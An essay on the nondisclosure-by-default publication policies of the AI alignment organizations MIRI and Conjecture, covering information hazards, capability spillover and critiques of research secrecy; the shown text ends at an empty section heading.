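# Keeping alignment research unpublished by default: the policies of MIRI and Conjecture

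## The two organizations and the meaning of "nondisclosed by default"

A research group that practices nondisclosure by default keeps its findings internal unless someone in the group decides to release them. Two organizations that work on the safety of advanced AI have publicly adopted such a policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced its policy in November 2018. Conjecture, a startup in London, announced one at its launch in April 2022 and published detailed internal rules that July.

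Both organizations departed from their field's routine practice of posting papers to a free public repository before review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, a news report from the week after MIRI's announcement, described MIRI as the first organization to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI developer OpenAI, did not go as far as endorsing the step, but told the reporter that it seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

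### MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until it changed the wording in 2007. MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Before 2018 it published mathematical work towards that end. Its 2014 research agenda dealt with the theory of systems that must reason about both themselves and the world they are part of. Its results included logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and functional decision theory, an account of rational choice. MIRI calls the aim of such work "deconfusion", which means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense.

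MIRI was already somewhat cautious about publishing in those years. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018), in which Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the new policy, quotes the MIRI board member Anna Salamon, who recalls that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. In 2018, MIRI went from checking particular papers to a general presumption against release.

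Conjecture, unlike MIRI, began as a for-profit company. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, planned to sell products and use the investment to expand alignment research. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) listed Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers, and said that the founders retained complete control. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source research community known for releasing language models to the public, so the new rule was a change of practice for them too. The company planned to study existing kinds of language models, partly through interpretability, which means working out what a neural network is computing internally. It also intended to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research. In the announcement, "non-disclosure-by-default"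 meant that everything the company shared would first go through an internal review.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) says that the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, while critics of the company put its founding in late 2021. Either date is about three years or more after MIRI's announcement and before Conjecture's own rules appeared.

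### One result, two uses

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable, whatever goals they pursue. These labels describe what researchers are trying to do, and they are a poor guide to how others can use a finding.

One item on Conjecture's first research agenda, locating and editing the factual knowledge inside a language model, illustrates the difficulty. An alignment researcher could use such a method to check and correct what a model has learned, but a product engineer could also use it to find out why a model keeps failing at some task, fix the fault and ship a better model. Similarly, a model that ignores its users' instructions is both badly aligned and hard to sell, so fixing the alignment problem also helps make the model marketable.

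Capability spillover is the name for this: someone, whether the original authors or a stranger, uses an alignment insight to build more capable AI. MIRI and Conjecture both worry about it because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Estimates of how long AGI will take go by the name "timelines". If spillover shortens the wait, alignment researchers have less time to finish, and their own paper may have cost them that time. (MIRI had further reasons for its policy, among them the hope that researchers would think more freely in private.)

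### Information hazards

True information that is dangerous to spread is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately left open whether the benefits of spreading the information outweigh the risk, so calling a result an information hazard does not imply that anyone should hide it.

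Bostrom classified these hazards by how the information spreads and by its effects. In the first group, he separated data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already in print, which saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it.

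All three have counterparts in machine learning. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives as examples of presumptive hazards leaks of code that trains networks faster and leaks of a new theory that leads to faster training. These correspond fairly closely to Bostrom's data and idea hazards. The policy also lists letting outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in an already published speed-up technique. That interest might be a clue that the technique works.

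Bostrom's second heading, effects, is broad, and much of what it covers has nothing to do with AI. One case that fits the definition is a letter truthfully telling a dying mother that her son has been killed in a war. The information hurts the person who receives it, ruining her last days. Another is physicists' work on quantum and particle theory, which later served as the foundation for the atomic bomb. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, where progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, regardless of who their rivals are.

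The short form "infohazard" has the same ambiguity. Conjecture notes that people use the word both for information that directly harms the hearer and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong hands. Its policy covers only one kind of information in the second category, information that speeds up AGI capabilities. The written policy expressly excludes public-relations and reputational risks.

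For many findings, nobody has worked out whether they are dangerous. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, recommends in its reading notes on the subject the phrase "potential information hazard" where there is some chance of harm but no specific reason to expect it. Much alignment research falls into this category. Soares describes many insights in the vicinity of alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

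### What a default decides

Under nondisclosure by default, a research result stays inside the organization unless someone makes the case for releasing it. Under open publication, researchers expect to publish, and anyone who wants to withhold a result has to argue for doing so.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a way to make the inner workings of a small neural network easier to understand, and a colleague notices that the altered network also learns slightly faster. The speedup could be a quirk of one small test or the beginning of a general method for training large models more cheaply. Finding out would take two people several months, and everyone is busy.

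In a group that publishes openly, a researcher writes up a result and posts it. A colleague could object, but a hunch that the result is dangerous is a weak reason to stop a useful paper. With the same information, MIRI after November 2018 would keep the result internal, without anyone having to object, until someone made a case for releasing it. Soares wrote that such a case would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside". Showing that the result was harmless would not ordinarily be enough, since the person asking for release would also have to say what good it would do.

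The default matters most when a group has little time for review. Suppose a group produces twenty results a year and can properly examine only five. The default determines whether it publishes the other fifteen. If the group could examine all twenty, and weighed harms and benefits by the same standard under either default, the choice of default would make little difference. But examining theoretical work properly may take a very long time. Soares thought it very hard to know what ideas might follow five or ten years after a given insight, so a result could wait most of a decade to be assessed.

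Conjecture's policy includes worked scenarios for staff. In one, which is close to the invented case, someone on a public project has an idea for experiments that might improve capabilities. The policy suggests raising it privately with the project lead or the infohazard coordinator, who knows every restricted project and rules on doubtful cases. If nobody knows whether the information is hazardous, Conjecture considers it safer to assume that it is. Staff could then start a separate secret project to find out, and make the work public if it proves safe. In a second scenario, the idea helps alignment and the employee thinks it very unlikely to boost capabilities, so the employee may discuss it without treating it as secret. An employee who is really unsure which scenario applies should follow the first.

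The two presumptions also differ in scope. MIRI's covers most of what its researchers discover, whatever the subject. Under Conjecture's 2022 rules, which sort projects into secret, private and public, only new projects that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" are presumed secret. "Conceivably" is a low bar, so this may include many projects at a company that studies large language models.

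The simplest argument for leaning towards silence is that, as Nonlinear records in its notes, it is much easier to disclose a secret later than to make disclosed information secret again. But this argument is easy to overstate, because the effects of delay can't be undone either. Soares accepted that late release leaves others less time to build on a finding and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

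A general default has another advantage over case-by-case secrecy, which follows from Bostrom's discussion of attention. An adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A group that publishes nearly everything therefore draws attention to a project when it goes quiet about it. If the group publishes very little, it withholds dull results as well as dangerous ones, so outsiders learn almost nothing from any particular omission. This also makes it hard for a donor or a fellow researcher to tell whether the group has found anything.

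### Delayed releases and trade secrets

AI companies sometimes hold back a finished model while they test it or add safeguards. They have often announced the model already, and they generally mean to release it once some condition is met. MIRI's nondisclosure by default is similar, but it applies to ideas, including half-formed ones, and sets no date for their release. Outsiders may never hear that a given result exists. An organization can withhold both ideas and models. Conjecture also chose not to release its own models by default, while leaving room for exceptions.

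Trade secrecy differs from withholding infohazards in whom a leak would harm. Bostrom classes it separately as an intellectual property hazard, in which a firm risks losing its competitive position because another firm obtains its knowledge. An infohazard in Conjecture's sense could harm everyone, including its owner, and a leak to a university or charity would be just as bad as one to a competitor.

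This difference may show in whom the rules allow an organization to tell. MIRI kept open the option of sharing findings with other closed safety research groups. Conjecture's policy also permits sharing with other organizations, and its example is a project known to both Conjecture and Redwood Research, another alignment organization. A firm guarding a commercial advantage would have less reason to plan to share findings with others doing similar work. Soares did compare MIRI's policy with the "stealth mode" of startups, but he was referring to its benefit for concentration, since founders report that they work better without an audience.

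With Conjecture, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether secrecy serves safety or commercial interests. A method for training networks faster is an infohazard under its policy, but would also be worth money to a company with products to sell. Bostrom, citing an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on secrecy in national security, warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. This is not evidence of bad faith at Conjecture, but outsiders cannot confirm its stated motive from the secrecy alone.

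### Timeline

- April 2017: In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute reports that its senior staff now think shorter AGI timelines more likely than they did before. It starts a new set of research directions that year and looks for software engineers.
- November 2018: MIRI describes those directions in general terms, withholds the technical details and announces that most of its results will be nondisclosed by default.
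- December 2020: MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports limited progress on the work begun in 2017. Soares judges that it has "largely failed", in a statement that MIRI (2020) also posted to the forum LessWrong.
- March 2022: Conjecture forms, by its own dating. It launches publicly on 8 April, publishes its infohazard policy on 29 July and reviews its first eight months on 23 November.
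- 2024: MIRI makes public communication and policy change its top priority while continuing to support some technical research, as Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reports.

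## Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

MIRI tried closed research on a smaller scale before it made nondisclosure the default. In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would keep some new, exploratory work private until at least late that year. Its researchers did not know whether the work might also help people build more capable AI, and MIRI wanted to spare them from weighing that question for every new result. Staff planned to reconsider in the autumn whether to make any of the projects public.

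The broader policy of November 2018 had no such review date. Nate Soares explained it in a long post that several colleagues helped write. He wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to the same decision. He therefore only outlined some of his reasons, and testing them requires filling in steps he left out.

### What the announcement revealed

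Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The method works on many kinds of tasks, but it produces systems whose reasoning engineers mostly cannot read. Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for optimization, as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start for transparency and alignment. MIRI also hoped to find parts of cognition that people could follow step by step, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. At the same time, it was running experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

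The ideas came from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before it runs. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks. The new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI's earlier mathematics had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Much of the post asks such engineers to apply. Soares told them that the new algorithms would not do practical tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see only academic interest in them.

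MIRI withheld the technical details. The post described roughly what the team wanted to build and which language it was using, but included no algorithms or experiments. Soares did mention that, while working on the new ideas, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of "tiling agents", an older problem about how a reasoning system can trust the successors it builds. He expected the paper to be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI's older theoretical programme stayed partly public. In a newsletter four days later, MIRI (2018) pointed readers to a set of mathematical exercises for newcomers and a finished series of posts on embedded agency, its name for the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

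Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and some readers there had trouble judging the work from this description. Charlie Steiner commented that he expected any model that could classify pictures of cats to be complicated, whatever its building blocks. He sketched one possible design, made of small reusable units each about the size of a human thought, but doubted that people would understand even that one after training. He ended his comment still unsure what "designed for transparency and alignability" would mean in practice.

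Another commenter, John_Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization". Its researchers used the word both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to arrange the world to its liking. He believed the two usually call for quite different algorithms. Steiner and John_Maxwell could criticize a summary, but they could not check whether the unpublished work already dealt with their objections.

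### Spillover is hard to predict

Soares expected most of MIRI's value to come from its research succeeding and giving AI researchers a principled theory of alignable systems that they could learn and use. His fear of capability spillover was mainly about that theory. He compared it with two existing pieces of mathematics to explain why he could not say whether publishing it would be safe.

One is interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic introduces small rounding errors, and a user who sees only the final number cannot tell how large they have become. In interval arithmetic, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, for example, the program reports that its square root lies between 2 and 3. Devising this method took hard thought about errors, but it does not speed up any calculation, because the program has to work out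 two numbers instead of one. A programmer would adopt it only for the guarantee that the answer lies within the bounds. If alignment theory turned out like this, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible, because it would help developers with safety without helping anyone reach AGI sooner.

The other is probability theory. Nobody can classify pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. An alignment theory like this could open up lines of capabilities research that its authors never had in mind. Soares thought it was much less clear that distributing such a theory widely would do good.

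He concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing information and accept delays, possibly very long ones, because it is so hard to foresee where an insight will lead.

It is plausible that nobody can foresee where an insight will lead, but then nobody can foresee its uses in safety either. Under the policy, MIRI normally releases a result only when someone can name a specific safety benefit. A researcher could probably name one for a narrow technique, but would struggle to do so for a deep and general idea like probability theory, which is the kind Soares considers most important.

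The analogy also suggests that the wait might be long. Mathematicians worked out classical probability centuries before anyone trained an image classifier. If they had kept it private until they knew where it led, they would have delayed machine learning and every other use of probability in between.

Another passage in the post weakens the worry somewhat. Soares argued that humanity could reach AGI by trial and error, without clear concepts of what it was doing, just as evolution produced human intelligence with no model of the process. If so, capabilities researchers do not need MIRI's theory, though it might still save them time. The harm from publishing would then be that AGI arrived sooner than it otherwise would have.

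Soares conceded that spillover matters less if timelines are short. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, were about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research and would be useful mainly for what it could do directly for deep-learning systems. He declined to rely on this because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if they were short. This is a reasonable hedge, but if timelines are short, secrecy prevents little harm and withholds useful research when there is least time to use it. MIRI could not dismiss that possibility, because its senior staff had shifted towards shorter timelines in 2017, though its researchers still gave medium-to-high probability to scenarios with no AGI by 2035.

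A LessWrong commenter, rk, raised the question of which research is dangerous. On a view like MIRI's, intelligence may require many fundamental insights, safety requires similar ones, and people should share them cautiously. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, took seriously the possibility of "prosaic" AGI, which developers could build without such insights. rk suggested that some research could then help align prosaic systems without contributing to the kind of AGI that worried MIRI, and thought it coherent to support both approaches at once. If so, how much to publish could depend on the type of research.

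Jack Clark gave the most sympathetic public response to the spillover worry, telling Axios that the questions MIRI was grappling with were worth debating. The Axios reporter called MIRI's move the most extreme reaction yet to researchers' doubts about openness. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2018) wrote that "Secrecy is not so crazy" and that many AI researchers were privately wondering when to keep work to themselves. Some worried that people could easily repurpose an innovation, and others that somebody would eventually build a powerful and unsafe system.

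Clark also cited OpenAI's charter, published that April, in which the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. But the same sentence says that sharing safety research will become more important. OpenAI was distinguishing capabilities work, which it might withhold, from safety work, which it meant to share. Soares argued that nobody can reliably make this distinction for research like MIRI's.

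### Ideas that researchers avoid

A second argument is that keeping research private helps researchers think freely. MIRI's researchers know that alignment work sometimes leads to capabilities advances. Checking whether a particular idea might do so takes effort, which they usually haven't made when the idea first occurs to them. According to Soares, many of them therefore flinch away from it. He thought that the ideas they avoided covered a wide area, which might well include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. If researchers know that nothing they say will be shared, they can explore an idea first and consider its safety later.

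Soares cites reports from MIRI's staff. The institute had held closed retreats and set aside closed rooms where everyone understood that ideas would stay private unless all of them actively supported a release, and that even then a release might require a long and irritating procedure. Researchers said that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further. Soares said he had noticed the inhibition too.

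He gave no measurements, such as a count of ideas or a comparison with an open retreat of the same length. A few days away with like-minded colleagues might loosen anyone's thinking, even without a promise of secrecy. The participants also knew what effect the secrecy was supposed to have, which makes their reports less reliable. And brainstorming can range further without producing better ideas. MIRI could have tested this fairly easily by alternating open and closed retreats and asking a colleague who did not know which was which to grade the notes.

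Still, MIRI is apparently not alone in this experience. Ben Pace, the most active commenter under Bensinger's post, found this argument more surprising than the others and asked whether it matched anyone else's experience. A commenter posting as Davidmanheim said it did. He said that people who work on biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent the things they fear, because the discussion could prompt bad actors to look into them. He thought that having to keep what one thinks about separate from what one discusses is a real burden.

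His account supports the general claim that caution is a burden, but he was describing a wall between thinking and talking, and MIRI's policy removes only part of it. Colleagues can speak more freely to one another but have to be more guarded than before with everyone outside the institute.

The argument rests on the researchers' worry that their ideas might be dangerous, and would hold even if none of them were. Soares accepted this, writing that MIRI benefited from postponing the assessment even when the fears turned out on reflection to be paranoid or silly. But the argument does not justify the whole policy, because it supports privacy only while researchers are thinking. After they finished, colleagues could review the result and publish it unless they found a problem. This would still meet the need that Soares described.

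A defender of the policy could answer that people who expect to publish will start to censor themselves well before the review. One commenter argued something similar in response to Evan Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI*. In that post Hubinger, a new researcher at MIRI, announced that MIRI had agreed to exempt his work from the policy. The commenter thought that social incentives in machine learning favour publication so strongly that many people will decide a result is "obviously safe" without enough evidence. In this account, the policy aimed to remove the pressure to decide too early, without overriding what researchers concluded after careful thought. If everyone on a project thought its results should obviously be public, they should be published with little bureaucracy. This rule is milder than the 2018 post suggests, and it fits the evidence from the closed rooms better.

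### Working without an audience

Soares also thought that privacy helps people concentrate, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He observed that early-stage scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated. He suggested that isolation may make it easier to develop a new way of dividing up a problem, because the researcher does not have to keep translating it into the language that others already use. In his experience, people do not notice how much effort they spend imagining how their work will look to others until they spend a long time in a closed room.

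This argument persuaded Pace. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and said those years gave him a confidence in his mathematical ability that did not depend on consensus or fashion. Grothendieck recalled that many of the brilliant students he met afterwards did beautiful work inside a framework others had built and never tried to disturb it. After reading this, Pace found MIRI's decision "quite sensible".

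Examples like this are weak evidence, because historians write about the isolated scientists who succeeded. They are unlikely to mention someone who spent three years alone on a mistake that a colleague could have caught in an afternoon. Judging whether isolation helps requires knowing how often it fails, and neither Soares nor Pace had figures for that.

MIRI had also given some evidence in favor of publishing. In a footnote to its 2017 update, MIRI listed the time researchers spend writing for outsiders as a reason for closed work, but added that in practice the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers often outweigh that time. Soares made a similar observation about logical induction in the 2018 post, saying that its authors became less confused as they wrote the paper. Because the purpose of this kind of research is to think clearly, explaining an idea to a stranger may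 be part of the work. MIRI's staff could write careful papers for one another, but colleagues who already share an idea's assumptions are less likely to ask about them.

Like the point about avoided ideas, this reason doesn't depend on the research being dangerous. Pure mathematicians whose work had no conceivable effect on AI could keep it private for the same reason. Many researchers do this informally, keeping a project to themselves for a year or two and publishing once it works.

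### Unfinished ideas and their readers

Soares argued that outsiders would lose little by waiting for MIRI to formalize its ideas. He thought its current research was, at best, at the stage of Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism. Faraday discovered a wide array of electromagnetic phenomena in the nineteenth century, guided by an intuition he could not formalize and could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same content in a few equations, and Soares argued that most practical scientists lose little by skipping the notes and waiting for the equations.

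As evidence, he pointed to how MIRI's published work had been received. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory. He said they were not supposed to, since the theories were meant to make their authors less confused. People who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to infer why it did the research often misunderstood it badly, and he concluded that they were not getting much out of his "current ramblings". He wrote that keeping quiet would have felt like a much greater loss if other researchers had been as worried about the same confusions as MIRI was.

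The comparison with Faraday could equally support publishing. By Soares's account, Maxwell found his formalism by reading Faraday's work. Most people had no use for Faraday's notes, but Maxwell needed them, and Faraday could hardly have known beforehand who that reader would be. Soares was probably right that the average engineer would gain nothing from MIRI's half-formed ideas, but a few other readers might have finished them.

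In a comment on Bensinger's post, Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out trainees. He argued that if AGI is still fairly far off, many of the people who will make the breakthroughs are not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years reads its existing work to find out whether they can do this kind of research, and by the time they arrive they have been thinking along the right lines for years. Hobson suggested that MIRI post material online once its researchers understood the area well enough to be confident that the material was safe, rather than stream its discussions to the world. He thought formal papers unnecessary, because "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated".

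TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects and limited ambitions, agreed with Hobson and wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had about some new way of doing optimization. But TurnTrout understood why MIRI had chosen the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had anticipated the complaint. He acknowledged that some outside researchers were trying to resolve the same confusions as MIRI and that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with them, which he considered a real drawback. He suggested that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

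Duplicated work can be useful. John_Maxwell gave the example of NASA, which by his account has three independent teams write the same software from one specification, then runs all three versions and goes with the majority when they disagree. This works because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. He thought the same reasoning favoured having several independent AI safety teams, each with its own approach. Keeping research private would help the teams stay independent. But NASA's method depends on comparing the finished versions, and nobody can compare MIRI's ideas with another team's while MIRI keeps them private.

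Soares's claim that outsiders cannot use MIRI's ideas is also hard to reconcile with his fear of spillover. If the ideas are too confused to help alignment researchers who study the same problems, it is not obvious how capabilities researchers, who mostly don't, would use them to build more powerful AI. The two claims are compatible if they apply at different times. Early on, the ideas are of little use to anyone, so MIRI loses nothing by waiting, but once they become clear and powerful, MIRI has to be careful because they might be dangerous.

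This makes the position consistent, but together Soares's arguments give MIRI a reason to keep a result private at every stage, unless it can show that the finished theory resembles interval arithmetic. His comparison with Faraday suggests to outside researchers that MIRI will share its ideas once they are clear enough to be worth reading. But his worry about spillover is strongest at that point, because a clear, general theory is the easiest to misuse.

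### Leaving the decision until later

Soares accepted that MIRI would eventually have to share useful findings for them to influence how anyone builds AI. His last argument was that MIRI would know more later about what to release and to whom. In the meantime, it could decide which findings to develop further. He wanted to base that decision on "differential technological development", the idea that people should try to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. MIRI could also choose a different audience for each finding, releasing some to the general public and others only to groups with strong security and a commitment to the common good.

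In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) had already described the kind of AGI project it had in mind as a recipient. To be adequate, a project would have to keep its own research closed, have trustworthy leadership, give alignment heavy priority and be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions, but it still intended to share new insights and techniques with leading developers as its understanding improved. In 2018, Soares was prepared to share unfinished work early if a project with the right commitments and a large interest in deconfusion asked for it.

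Waiting to publish is most valuable when it brings new information. MIRI could expect to learn some relevant things by waiting, such as whether deep learning was heading towards AGI and which companies were leading. But the readers from whom MIRI was withholding its research may be best placed to answer other questions, such as whether a theoretical idea has a flaw or an unexpected use.

Deferring publication also creates a practical problem, because a result that no one reconsiders stays unpublished without anyone deciding that it should. The policy set no review date, so busy researchers would have to find time to reconsider each result themselves, and the 2018 post had just made exposition a secondary priority.

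### The costs, and why they looked affordable

Soares did not pretend that the policy was free. He listed five costs and expected them to be substantial.

| Cost | What Soares expected |
|---|---|
| MIRI will find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they are | MIRI would work hard to offset some of the loss |
| Researchers elsewhere will not get MIRI's insights as they arise | He was not very worried about this for the time being |
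| Visitors, remote scholars and other outsiders will give MIRI less feedback | MIRI would probably pay this in full |
| Donors will have less work to judge, so funding and other help will be harder to get | MIRI would probably pay this in full |
| Keeping secrets has social costs and takes administrative effort | MIRI would probably pay this in full |

He was relaxed about the loss to researchers elsewhere because he thought MIRI's unfinished ideas would not help them much. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the comparison with Faraday holds, and TurnTrout's comment suggests that he somewhat underestimated the loss.

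MIRI had known about these drawbacks for years, and Soares said they were why it had not adopted the policy sooner. But by 2018 MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, as it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico helped bring AI safety to mainstream researchers' attention. Soares also thought that outreach and field-building now made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI safety, and that MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem. Pace accepted this reasoning but called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. He thought it made sense only because MIRI had decided to focus entirely on research progress for the next few years.

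MIRI's finances had also changed. Clark reported that MIRI had received millions of dollars during the 2017 cryptocurrency boom from people who had profited from the rise of Ethereum, which allowed it to plan for the long term. In its November 2018 fundraising post, MIRI (2018) reported income of about $4.3 million since January and reserves to cover about a year and a half of spending. But its spending was growing quickly, from $2.1 million in 2017 to an expected $3.5 million or so in 2018, and it estimated $4.8 million for 2019, mostly because it hoped to hire. MIRI could therefore risk disappointing some donors for a while, but it still needed their support in the longer run, and Soares still described funding as "something of a bottleneck".

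The fundraiser began four days after the announcement, so it is an early but rough test of whether donors minded. MIRI (2018) reported that 345 donors gave $946,981, which fell between its two targets. The first, $500,000, would have brought the year's income up to the central budget estimate for 2019, and the second, $1.2 million, up to the top of the estimated range. Giving was lower than in the previous winter's fundraiser, which passed its highest target of $1.25 million with the help of a month of matched donations and a cryptocurrency boom. Donors clearly did not abandon MIRI after the policy was announced, but the drop is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy because the previous year was so unusual.

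The drawback of publishing less that MIRI most hoped to reduce was its effect on hiring. A group that shares less of its research has fewer chances to try working with people and see whether the collaboration suits both sides. MIRI planned to meet candidates in person instead, through internships, a summer fellowship and a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. In late 2017 it had set a goal of adding about ten research staff over two years. A year later it had added two and still called ten doable, though ambitious. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three hires, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and lowered the most likely total by the end of 2019 to between six and eight.

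Secrecy may have contributed to the shortfall. Hobson's point about trainees suggests that candidates have less reason to join an institute if they cannot read its current work. But MIRI had set a high target, and it was looking for people who had programming ability and agreed with its outlook, a rare combination that would have been hard to find under any publication policy.

### The prediction of faster research

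Despite these costs, Soares expected the policy to bring "a significant net speed-up" to MIRI's research, because MIRI had already found it helpful to let researchers have insights first and decide later whether to publish them.

The claim that research would go faster matters most to the case for the policy, since neither the avoided ideas nor the gain in focus would justify keeping the research private without it. Soares did not say how anyone would recognize the speed-up, though MIRI already had a rough way to do so. In the 2017 update, he had scored the institute's progress in five areas of its public research from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), compared the scores for 2015 and 2016 with his earlier predictions, and made new predictions for 2017. Some of the earlier predictions were well off. For error tolerance, he had predicted a 3 in both years and awarded a 1 each time. The scores were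 subjective, but readers could see where he had been wrong. The 2018 post contains no such scores or predictions for the closed research.

Soares's 2020 verdict that the research had failed does not settle whether it would have gone better in public. His prediction was also only about MIRI. MIRI's own researchers would get most of the time the policy saved, but people like TurnTrout would lose much of the time it wasted. Alignment research as a whole could therefore have slowed down even if Soares was right about MIRI.

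## What MIRI shared with staff, outsiders and the public

Soares wanted MIRI's researchers to share ideas freely with one another, but he did not explain how widely results would circulate inside the institute. The fullest public account of how they circulated comes from Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 until June 2017. She left seventeen months before the announcement, so she can only describe how the secrecy began, and Soares disputes parts of her account.

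### Safety checks on published work

MIRI checked some results for danger while it was still publishing most of its work. Nate Soares quoted Anna Salamon's list of MIRI habits that she would have found "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion. One was vetting logical induction, which she said involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She considered MIRI's similar care over timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, an even more extreme example.

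Soares touched on why such abstract work might be a worry. He thought real AI systems might well use probabilities when reasoning about mathematics, which is the subject of logical induction. So a theory that no engineer could use in 2016 might help somebody design a more capable system later.

Salamon did not say who made the checks, how long they took or what would have stopped publication. In both known examples, MIRI approved the theory and released it. If MIRI rejected anything in those years, outsiders would not have heard about it.

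### Taylor's account of 2017

Taylor joined MIRI after a master's degree at Stanford, choosing it over a machine learning job at Google, and contributed to logical induction. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes her time at MIRI and in the circle around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit led by Salamon that ran workshops on reasoning. The post covers many subjects, including secrecy.

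She traces the change to early 2017, when the leaders of both organizations came to believe in short timelines. By her account, MIRI then became very secretive, and she learned almost nothing about the secret projects many of her colleagues worked on. Her account fits MIRI's strategy update from that April.

She says that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. MIRI had not publicly described this rule. She says researchers were supposed to take their projects to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

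Such a rule prevents people from discovering a secret project by asking around. Suppose an institute has ten researchers, two of whom are on a secret project. If a colleague asks everyone at lunch what they are doing, eight people answer and two decline, and the colleague learns that a secret project exists and who is on it. But the rule also restricts the eight people who have nothing to hide, and the executive has to notice which of the forty-five possible pairs of researchers ought to be talking.

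In a second post that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor 2021), she identified the executive as Soares and described the rule more strongly, as an instruction not to talk to one another about research. That would also stop someone on an open project from volunteering what they were doing, which a rule against asking would allow. She gave the same reason for the rule in both posts, and that reason only requires a ban on asking.

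Taylor also describes secrecy about things other than research results. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the question in their circle would bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. MIRI also withheld some mathematics about extortion and precommitment, where an agent commits in advance to carrying out or ignoring a threat. She says the harm MIRI expected from releasing it was mostly unspecified. If she is right, MIRI was guarding against more than capability spillover, the danger Soares emphasized in 2018.

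She says nobody pressured her to sign a nondisclosure agreement. MIRI's leaders referred her to Salamon for advice on the psychology of keeping secrets, but she did not take up the offer. She thought secrecy was taking priority over doing research reasonably fast. She did not object to weighing the benefits of secrecy, but she complained that nobody encouraged her to think as carefully about the benefits of publishing or the harm concealment might do.

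### Soares's replies

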